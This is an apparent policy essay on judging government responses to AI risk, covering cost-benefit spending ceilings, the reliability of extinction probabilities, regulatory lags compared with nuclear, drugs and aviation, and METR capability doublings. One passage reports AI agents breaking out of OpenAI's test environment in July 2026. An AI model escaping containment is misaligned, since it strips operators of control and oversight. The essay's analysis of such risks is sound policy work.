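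Suppose the risk is only 1 in 20,000 a year, and a government could halve it for $50 a person each year. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $250 a person. A government that declines to act meets the British limit but fails the cost-benefit test. So even someone who thinks the danger from AI is small can find the response inadequate if governments have not taken cheap precautions.

### Jones's argument from the value of life

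The cost-benefit test needs a price for risk. American agencies infer one from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, which is about what US agencies use. Britain's HSE used about £1 million in 2001, with higher values for risks that people particularly dread, so the same measure could pass the test in the US and fail it in Britain.

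*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the American figure to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a comparable effort might be worthwhile. Jones does not push the analogy far. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. Most of the loss was also private activity that people gave up, so 4% is a poor guide to what a government should budget.

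The next step uses only the value of life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). People can pay that much because it protects all their remaining years. If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, they could spread the payment over that time at 5 to 10% of income a year. The 1% figure is lower than the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question.

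A willingness to pay $100,000 matters only if money can remove the risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of $T$ years, at the end of which a catastrophe may kill everyone. Spending lowers its probability as follows:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\phi$ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, $x$ is spending per person and $N$ is the population. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones chooses it based on $\xi$, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

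In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, spending a year's GDP removes half of that half, and the period is 10 years. A person's remaining life is worth 180 years of average consumption. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures place no value on future generations. If people care about one future generation the size of the present one, the best level rises to 29.5%.

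Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs, zero in 33.1%, and in between in fewer than 2%, depending on whether the first dollar did enough good. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65.1% is not the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified.

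### A simple ceiling on spending

A short formula gives the most that a reduction in risk is worth:

$$\text{ceiling per person per year} = \frac{\text{value of life} \times \text{risk} \times \text{share of risk removed}}{\text{years}}$$

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing 20% of a 1% risk is worth at most $1,000 per person a year for 20 years, or about 1.2% of US GDP per head. Spending less than this is justified only if it achieves that reduction, and a cheaper way to achieve it would be better. The table shows how the limit changes with the risk, with the other inputs held fixed and a population of 330 million.

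| Risk over 20 years | Ceiling per person per year | Share of US GDP per head | US total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $0.10 | about 0.0001% | $33 million |
| 0.1% | $100 | 0.12% | $33 billion |
| 1% | $1,000 | 1.2% | $330 billion |
| 10% | $10,000 | 12% | $3.3 trillion |

The ceiling is proportional to each input. If spending removes only 1% of a 1% risk, the ceiling falls from $1,000 to $50.

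The formula also shows a problem in Jones's model, at least in the March 2025 version. The baseline spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, or $3,300 a year for 10 years, roughly 4% of GDP per head. But the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year, about $134,000 a person over the decade. Even if the 15.8% is a share of consumption, which is about $56,000 a head, the cost over the decade is $88,000.

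The discrepancy appears to arise because the model counts the reduction in risk over all 10 years of the period, but counts only one year of the consumption that people give up. Jones derives that some spending is worthwhile roughly when $\xi \times T \times W$ exceeds 1, where $W$ is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the cost counts in every year, the $T$ cancels and the result is 0.3, so the best level of spending is zero. In a rough calculation with this correction and Jones's own ranges, some spending is worthwhile in about one run in six, instead of two in three.

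The finding that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios therefore deserves little weight until someone reworks the simulations. The willingness-to-pay argument is unaffected, since avoiding a 1% risk is still worth $100,000 a person. In the corrected model, spending 1% of GDP is justified only if safety spending is more effective than Jones assumed. In the baseline, spending a year's US GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and safety research and testing might achieve that for much less.

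### Estimates from regulators' methods and growth theory

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more hopeful about what spending can achieve. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. This gives a risk of about 1.85% a decade. Each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next 10 years, which is about 10 times the risk of dying in a car accident.

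They then list measures against all three dangers, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion in total over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit arrives at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

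The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 points, which is a judgement unsupported by measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. At the same rate, $1 trillion would buy a quarter-point reduction, which costs $28 trillion in Jones's baseline.

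AI accounts for at most $10 billion of their $400 billion, and most of the rest goes to defences against pandemics. A government could therefore accept their whole case and still spend little on AI. But the AI spending is easy to justify on its own, since on their cautious assumptions $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk a society should accept in return for the growth that AI may bring. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. A hypothetical planner who cares only about human welfare compares an economy growing at 1.75% a year with one that grows at 30% because of AI but carries some chance of immediate extinction. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The acceptable risk depends almost entirely on $\theta$,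 which measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

| Risk aversion, $\theta$ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When $\theta$ is 1 or less, welfare can rise without limit, so a vast increase in wealth can make up for a large chance of extinction. When $\theta$ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth adds only modestly to lives that are already good. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. But those studies measure how people handle ordinary gains and losses, and they concede that applying the results to the survival of humanity is "uncharted territory". The table provides the tolerance needed for the residual-risk test, but its range is too wide to settle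 a dispute.

The paper also estimates what the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. Even at $\theta = 1$, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year. To eliminate a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. These amounts are for complete safety, which no one can buy. They indicate how much people stand to lose, but a budget would also have to reflect how much risk the spending removes.

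Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment colossal, but their figures are old. They cite about $50 million spent worldwide on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people working in 2022 on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. These figures leave out the testing institutes, whose budgets are small beside the ceilings above, and most of what companies spend on their own models.

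The verdict holds even if spending is much higher. Suppose US public spending on AI safety is $1 billion a year, 50 times those grants. That is about $3 a person, which is the ceiling for a risk of about 1 in 33,000 over 20 years. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher, and that public money could remove a fifth of it, should find the spending too low. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, taken over 20 years, the ceiling would be about $125 billion a year. If the risk is 1 in a million, the ceiling is $33 million a year, and $1 billion is too much.

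### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a physical theory or personal judgement. Insurers use past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases. Astronomers can use a physical theory to estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, while the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. Growiec and Prettner list guesses by prominent researchers that range from 0% to almost 100%.

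A forecaster's record on other questions does little to show whether their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would greatly overestimate rare dangers, but detecting the difference reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Scoring rules can also penalize forecasters heavily for calling an event impossible when it then happens, which encourages high estimates. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting, which could push the estimates up further.

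They also object on grounds of legitimacy. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a guess about extinction is not one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would heavily burden particular people and companies for a speculative benefit.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because for many measures it is enough that the risk exceeds some low value. A person may have no idea whether the risk is 1% or 1 in a million. If they give the 1% figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the overall risk is still about 1 in 10,000, and the ceiling for the United States is $3.3 billion a year. Defending spending of $33 million a year, the ceiling for a risk of 1 in a million, would require confidence that the risk is tiny, and the lack of evidence undermines that confidence as much as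 it undermines the 1% estimate.

The same reasoning could justify spending against any imaginable disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of an alien invasion to show why a number is not authoritative by itself. The comparison is less apt for AI than it was in 2022, because the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 showed that systems can act outside their operators' control. But the incident did not show how often such an escape would end in mass death, which is the number in dispute.

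The UK Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) rules for uncertain hazards are a useful model because they were written for ordinary industries. HSE does not treat the absence of evidence of a risk as evidence that there is no risk. As uncertainty grows, it requires stricter measures, especially if the harm would be irreversible or could affect later generations. It also warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which the need for more information becomes an excuse to put off a decision. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit analysis but also tells officials to find out what worries the public and why.

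The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, describes how governments can act without knowing how likely a harm is. They could reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. This works well for cyberattacks, since good backups make a hospital safer however often attacks happen. It helps less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to adapt, and it gives no figure for how much resilience is enough.

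Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability estimates are too unreliable to justify a costly restriction by themselves, but the estimates are good enough to count against spending almost nothing, because that conclusion holds across a wide range of them. So an evaluator can use the severity standard with some confidence to call a small safety budget inadequate, and with much less confidence to say that a government should have banned open models.

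### What money, delay and rules achieve

All the spending arguments assume that money can buy safety. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, objects that the only known way to deal with a superintelligent system is to slow AI development dramatically, and that society will not do this because AI is worth too much. If he is right, the ceiling on spending has little use, because no safety programme is worth buying. Shulman and Thornley would point to research on alignment and on interpreting what happens inside a model. That research could absorb more money, but nobody has measured how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A government could sensibly increase spending in stages and check whether the methods work, which requires far less confidence than committing 1% of GDP.

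Gans also reports a challenge from the economist Judith Chevalier, that society's spending on asteroid protection implies a value of life of about $750,000, not $10 million. At that value, the ceiling for a 1% risk falls from $1,000 to $75 a person, or about $25 billion a year for the United States. But using a value derived from public spending on catastrophes to judge that spending would be circular, since whatever governments already spend would count as adequate. The $10 million figure comes from people's own choices about their safety, though those choices concern small, familiar risks.

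Jones's model treats the arrival of AI as given, so it leaves out the harm done by delaying it. That harm matters little for research grants but a great deal for pauses, licences or long reviews before release, and it is the best argument that critics of over-regulation have. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If advanced AI would cut that by a tenth through better medicine, each year of delay would expose the average American to an extra 0.09% risk of death. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.09 percentage points. For a person who puts that risk at 10%, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed even a hundredth of it. For a person who puts it at 0.1%, the delay would have to remove nearly all of it, so that person should oppose the delay. The tenth is only an illustration, and a smaller medical benefit would make delay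 easier to justify.

Spending is also a poor measure of a response that consists mainly of rules. California's frontier AI statute costs the state little because companies bear most of the cost, so comparing budgets would miss any protection it provides. The cost-benefit test can include such laws if it counts costs to everyone and compares them with the lives saved. At $10 million a life, a rule that costs companies $1 billion a year has to prevent 100 expected deaths a year. If AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone over the next 20 years, the expected toll in the United States is about 165,000 deaths a year, and the rule passes if it removes 0.06% of the risk. If the risk is 1 in a million, the expected toll is about 16 deaths a year, and the rule would fail even if it eliminated the risk.

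## Scoring against what past technologies received

Comparing the government response to AI with responses to earlier technologies requires only dates and legal texts. This avoids having to estimate how dangerous AI is, and such estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. The evaluator compares both the speed and the strength of the responses. The verdict can depend on which technologies the evaluator selects and, for each one, which event starts the clock and which response stops it.

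### Starting and stopping the clock

An evaluator can measure government's delay from the date of an invention, a popular product or a disaster. For cars, a natural start is 1908, when Ford's Model T began to make them affordable. The first federal car safety law followed in 1966, 58 years later. But the delay is less than a year if measured from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader accused car makers of neglecting safety.

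*Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of notes on how quickly Western governments react to inventions, estimates that regulation lagged by more than five years for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. But it also records that the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules for pausing trading in individual shares just over a month after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The commission did not have to wait for Congress because it already had authority over the exchanges.

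The choice of which response to count matters just as much. Connecticut limited the speed of motor vehicles in 1901, so an evaluator who counts a state speed limit as the response to cars, and uses the Model T as the starting point, would find that the response came before the starting point.

Consistency removes some of this freedom. The evaluator should measure every response time from the same kind of event to the same stage (adoption, say, or the day the duties begin), and compare the same level of government. This is not always possible, but the evaluator can at least show where the cases differ.

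### Six older technologies and AI

The table uses the starting events and responses that people cite most often.

| Technology | Starting event | Response | Lag | What the response required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | First bomb test, July 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 1 year | Government control of nuclear materials and facilities |
| Nuclear energy | First bomb test, July 1945 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), July 1957 | 12 years | Checks that the agency's help does not serve military purposes |
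| Recombinant DNA | First transfer of spliced genes into bacteria, 1973 | Guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), June 1976 | 3 years | Containment in laboratories that take NIH money |
| Aircraft | First powered flight, December 1903 | US Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years | Licences for pilots, certificates for aircraft |
| Cars | Model T, October 1908 | US vehicle safety act, September 1966 | 58 years | Federal safety standards for new cars |
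| Medicines | Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months | Evidence of safety before sale |
| Medicines | Maker withdraws thalidomide in West Germany, November 1961 | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 11 months | Evidence of effectiveness, and approval before sale |
| Social media | Launch of Facebook, February 2004 | EU Digital Services Act, October 2022 | 19 years | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks |
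| Social media | Launch of Facebook, February 2004 | UK Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 20 years | Platforms must act on illegal content and protect children |
| Frontier AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 32 months | Documentation; for the most powerful models, risk assessment and mitigation |

Counted from ChatGPT's release, the EU's duties for AI models took about as long as the NIH guidelines and far less time than the first American aviation law. That starting point favours the EU, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, which already wrote fluent text, in mid-2020. Counted from GPT-3, the lag is about five years, which is still short compared with the lags for aircraft, cars and social media.

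The lags for the older laws end at adoption, but the AI lag ends when the duties began to apply. The closer match would be the 20 months from ChatGPT's release to the EU AI Act's entry into force. The Commission's power to punish breaches by model developers took effect 44 months after the release. China was quicker than the EU, and its rules on public generative AI services were in force less than nine months after the release.

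A more serious mismatch is that most of the older responses are American and the AI response is European. Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the wait in the United States has already been longer for AI than for nuclear energy, recombinant DNA or the two medicines, though California's statute began to apply 37 months after the release.

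The table also leaves out technologies that never received a dedicated law, which makes past governments seem to have acted faster than they did. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American law still defines liability for faulty software poorly, decades after software became a mass product.

The AI rules are weaker than those for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The 1938 drug law let a company sell a new medicine after 60 days unless the regulator objected, and the 1962 amendments made the company wait for approval. Aviation and nuclear regulators step in even earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of models that companies use internally, notes that an American manufacturer needs a certificate before it test-flies a new aircraft, and a company needs a permit before it builds a test reactor.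 The study treats these as imperfect comparisons for AI, partly because accidents with them are usually more localised.

Neither the EU nor any American state requires a developer to obtain approval before it trains, tests or releases a frontier model. The EU's duties most resemble the Digital Services Act, under which companies assess their own risks and the regulator can fine them. By comparison, 32 months after the first powered flight, Congress was still almost 20 years from passing any aviation safety law. The AI rules are weaker than those for mature industries but strong for a technology this new.

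### Counting the delay in capability doublings

Thirty-two months is a short time in the history of cars, but AI systems changed a great deal over those months. One way to allow for this is to divide the delay by the time AI capability takes to double. The usual measure of capability, from the research non-profit METR, is the length of the tasks a model can complete.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. For most of them, engineers attempt the task under a clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% where this produced no valid measurement, it uses an expert's figure instead. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

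$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For GPT-4 it is about four minutes. The time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out in a study of coding agents.

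METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days). Later estimates are shorter. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at seven months each | Doublings at four months each |
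|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to the AI Act's entry into force | 20 | 2.9 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to the EU's duties for models | 32 | 4.6 | 8 |
| ChatGPT to the Commission's powers over models | 44 | 6.3 | 11 |
| New York's frontier law, from adoption to application | 12 | 1.7 | 3 |

The choice of rate matters because 4.6 doublings make tasks 24 times as long, while eight make them 256 times as long. Measurements of actual models fall in between. METR's table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which removes at most about a third of a doubling. At that rate, the EU's 32 months come to six or seven doublings.

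These doublings are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 took place below 30 minutes.

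Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates nearly matched METR's original chart. The chart therefore seems to track ability quite well even where the conversion into hours is poor. An evaluator can reasonably say that models advanced six or seven steps while the EU prepared its duties, but not that they could then do jobs a hundred times as long.

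Reliability is another limit. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and only 15 minutes at 80%. The gap is two doublings, or 14 months at the older rate. Both horizons grow at about the same pace, so the choice of success rate barely changes the number of doublings during a delay. But a given ability reaches 80% success later than it reaches 50%, and that lag matters more to a hospital than to a criminal who can try again.

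The measure also covers a narrow range of tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, human time predicted AI success poorly when METR tried the method on video tasks, and other researchers found the same for many kinds of economically useful work. An evaluator cannot infer from a software horizon how close a model is to helping someone design a pathogen. *The Customer Is the Builder* also follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend, so an evaluator cannot count doublings with any confidence for much of 2026.

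Finally, a fair comparison would also measure the older delays in doublings. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, and the speed record was about 280 when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, so top speed had doubled about three times in 22 years. By that measure, the EU's rules arrived after more technical change than the American aviation law did. The comparison is rough, though, because the technologies have no common unit, and a doubling of speed has little in common with a doubling of task length.

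Some lawyers think the number of doublings is irrelevant. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law should not chase technology, because general rules and case-by-case decisions by judges adapt better than early statutes. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to next year's model as well as this year's, so the EU's rules need not be out of date after six doublings. Relying on judges alone is harder to defend, because legal scholars cited by CSIS had found no court willing to treat a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence.

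### Choosing cases before seeing the lags

The median lag before the first response to the six older technologies is 11 years, and the EU acted on AI in about a quarter of that time. But the choice of technologies can reverse the verdict, even when all the dates are accurate. The median is one year for nuclear energy, medicines and recombinant DNA, which makes the EU look slow, and 22 years for aircraft, cars and social media, which makes it look very fast.

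The remedy is to choose cases by features that matter for AI, before looking at the lags. For example, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND study, treats nuclear technology as the closest model if AI is dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Genetic engineering fits better if AI is dangerous but easily accessible, and the internet fits better if AI poses minimal risks. A frontier model that needs a huge data centre is therefore closer to nuclear technology, while a capable model that anyone can download is closer to genetic engineering.

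For people who think the danger from AI is serious, the most relevant cases are recombinant DNA and nuclear energy, and national governments responded to both quickly. But someone who thinks AI poses little danger will compare it to the internet, so agreeing to judge by past technologies does not settle the disagreement about risk.

### Rules that followed deaths

The fastest responses in the table came after disasters. Congress passed a drug law in 1906 that did not require safety studies before sale, according to *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?* (Philbrick, 2023). In 1937 an untested liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, killed more than 100 people in 15 states, and Congress strengthened the law the next year. The table gives that response a lag of eight months, but 32 years had passed since the first drug law. Thalidomide, a sedative,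 left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, so the 1962 amendments to the U.S. drug law took five years if measured from the first sale.

Lawfare's *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* attributes the pattern to the incentives of members of Congress. They want to win re-election, have many issues to cover, and know far less than the engineers, so they wait for someone to raise an alarm. At a hearing on quantum technology, one congressman told a witness that he understood about half of what the witness said.

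A government that only matches this pattern will act after the first catastrophe. That was a poor way to regulate medicines, and it would be useless against a danger that kills most people. The EU and California did better than the usual precedent on this point, because they adopted their frontier AI rules before any AI disaster on the scale of thalidomide.

When biologists learned to splice genes, leading scientists voluntarily halted some experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to draft safety guidelines, as *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) recounts. The NIH turned this work into rules for the laboratories it funded, although no accident had prompted it to act. Its task was easier than an AI regulator's, since most of the laboratories depended on public money and the scientists themselves had asked for caution. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, published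 a criticism of journalists who treat slow lawmaking as inevitable. The gene-splicing case supports that criticism because it shows that long delays, though common, can be avoided.

### When the precedent itself failed

Nuclear energy has the shortest lag between invention and law, but the 1946 act did little to reduce the danger. The act transferred the wartime bomb project to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. In November 1947 the government authorised two more reactors to produce material for weapons. The commission went on to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress abolished it in 1974 after strong criticism of its regulation. Philbrick notes that Congress tends to move early on technologies the government built itself, so 1946 is a weak guide to how fast it should regulate private companies.

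The more ambitious attempt was a March 1946 proposal by a group of American officials and scientists for a world authority that would own or control the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. In June, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, adding penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

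The IAEA, established in July 1957 (IAEA 2016), was far weaker than the body proposed in the American plan. Its statute directs it to expand the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve military ends.

Four years after the first atomic bombs, the world had a failed plan for nuclear control and a second nuclear power. Four years after ChatGPT, it had a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue with one more session on its mandate, and an announced channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. The AI record compares well only because the nuclear one was so bad. An evaluator has to ask whether a precedent was adequate before using it as the standard.

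Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the nuclear talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough, including distrust between the two powers and conflicting interests around the world. They warn that this is a single case and list ways in which AI differs. Some make AI harder to control, since private companies build most of it, knowledge of it is widespread, and a secret AI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Others make control easier, since the great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than governments do today. The first of their nine lessons is that proposals which normally look naive may sometimes win serious support and even become official policy.

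### Precedents cited for restraint

Critics of over-regulation point to laws that they say came too soon or asked too much. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the "red flag" laws of nineteenth-century Britain, which required a person to walk ahead of a road locomotive. It argues that the laws kept people from the benefits of faster travel and left them unprepared for fast vehicles once Parliament lifted the restriction. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) blames the Radio Act of 1927 for decades of restrictions on broadcasters' speech. It does not weigh the reason for the act, which was that stations were drowning out one another's signals.

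The internet is the strongest example of light regulation. In the 1990s the United States let most online businesses develop without prior approval and dealt with harms afterwards. Technology Liberation Front, a blog that favours light regulation, credits this policy for American internet firms' global lead and blames Europe's more cautious approach for the lack of European rivals. The policy probably helped. But the United States also had a large market with one language, more venture capital and the universities where much of the internet began, and comparing two regions cannot separate these causes.

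People also disagree about whether the internet policy succeeded. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has argued that Congress was wrong to leave technology giants alone for 20 years, according to Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won’t be easy*. CSIS illustrates a remaining gap with the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company, although the software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian crossing the street.

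Nuclear power is the hardest case for people who want strict rules. American reactors became several times more expensive to build between the 1960s and the 1980s, as safety requirements grew, though high interest rates, long construction times and one-off designs also raised the cost. Many utilities that gave up on reactors burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear power has. Heavy safety rules can therefore cause deaths, and critics of strict AI rules make the same argument about delaying medical advances.

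The precedents for restraint are a good reason to be careful about licensing AI training, but a poor reason to object to disclosure rules. Red flag laws and reactor licences placed heavy burdens on every user or builder, and a licence to train AI models might do the same. California's requirement to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents is much less burdensome.

Light rules also have a poor precedent, however. CSIS describes a federal programme in which companies could voluntarily share information about cyber threats. Many signed up, but few shared anything useful. An airline scheme worked better because companies sent incident reports to an independent body, which made them anonymous before passing them on. This comparison is more useful for assessing the voluntary American measures of 2026 than any comparison of dates, because it concerns whether a particular design works.

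### What "faster than usual" establishes

The evidence supports the limited claim that the EU and China put binding rules on AI companies unusually soon after the release of the product that made AI popular. This counts against the view that governments everywhere ignored AI, and is a reason not to expect much faster legislation in ordinary times. The claim does not cover the US Congress, and it is much weaker if delay is measured against the pace of AI progress.

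The time a government takes to pass a law does not show whether the danger rose or fell. Congress passed no vehicle safety law until 1966, a lag of 58 years, but American road deaths per mile travelled had already fallen by about three-quarters since the early 1920s, as roads, cars and drivers improved and states wrote their own rules. Total deaths rose over the same period, to about 50,000 a year, because people drove so much more.

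## Scoring against expert recommendations and governments' own pledges

A government can legislate quickly and still leave out important measures. Another way to judge its response is to list what experts recommended, or what the government promised, and check how much of it the government has done. This method doesn't require estimating the risk or choosing past technologies for comparison, but the result depends heavily on who wrote the list.

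### Building the checklist

Each row of the checklist holds one recommendation. The evaluator records who first made it and when, which other panels repeated it, and who was supposed to act. Many recommendations drop out because they are addressed to companies. These can count against a government only if it could have required or funded the practice.

The evaluator then gives each recommendation one of four marks:

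- Not begun (0 points): nothing in operation does any part of the job. A speech or a pending bill leaves the mark at zero.
- Partial (1 point): a working measure does some of what the panel asked, or does it for some companies.
- Adopted (2 points) and enforced (3 points), with the same meanings as in the record of laws and institutes.

These marks, like the five-point scale for national portfolios, only show order, so the number of recommendations at each mark is more informative than the sum of the marks.

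The verdict can depend on the date from which a government's response time is counted. On 18 November 2026 a committee of British MPs told the government that it lacked legal powers to get access to AI models. Counting from that date, ministers had had under three weeks to respond by early December. But another Commons committee had already expressed "major concern" about access to developers' future models in May 2024, as Research Professional News reported. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* adds that this earlier committee tied the problem to the lack of powers of compulsion. It is therefore fairer to count from May 2024, which gives a response time of about 30 months.

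How widely experts share a recommendation is harder to record because the same people sit on many panels. The same recommendation from two panels with separately chosen members and different witnesses is better evidence of agreement than dozens of signatures on one letter.

### What the main lists ask for

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed specialists about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement. For seven statements, 98% agreed, including those calling for risk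 assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits of models.

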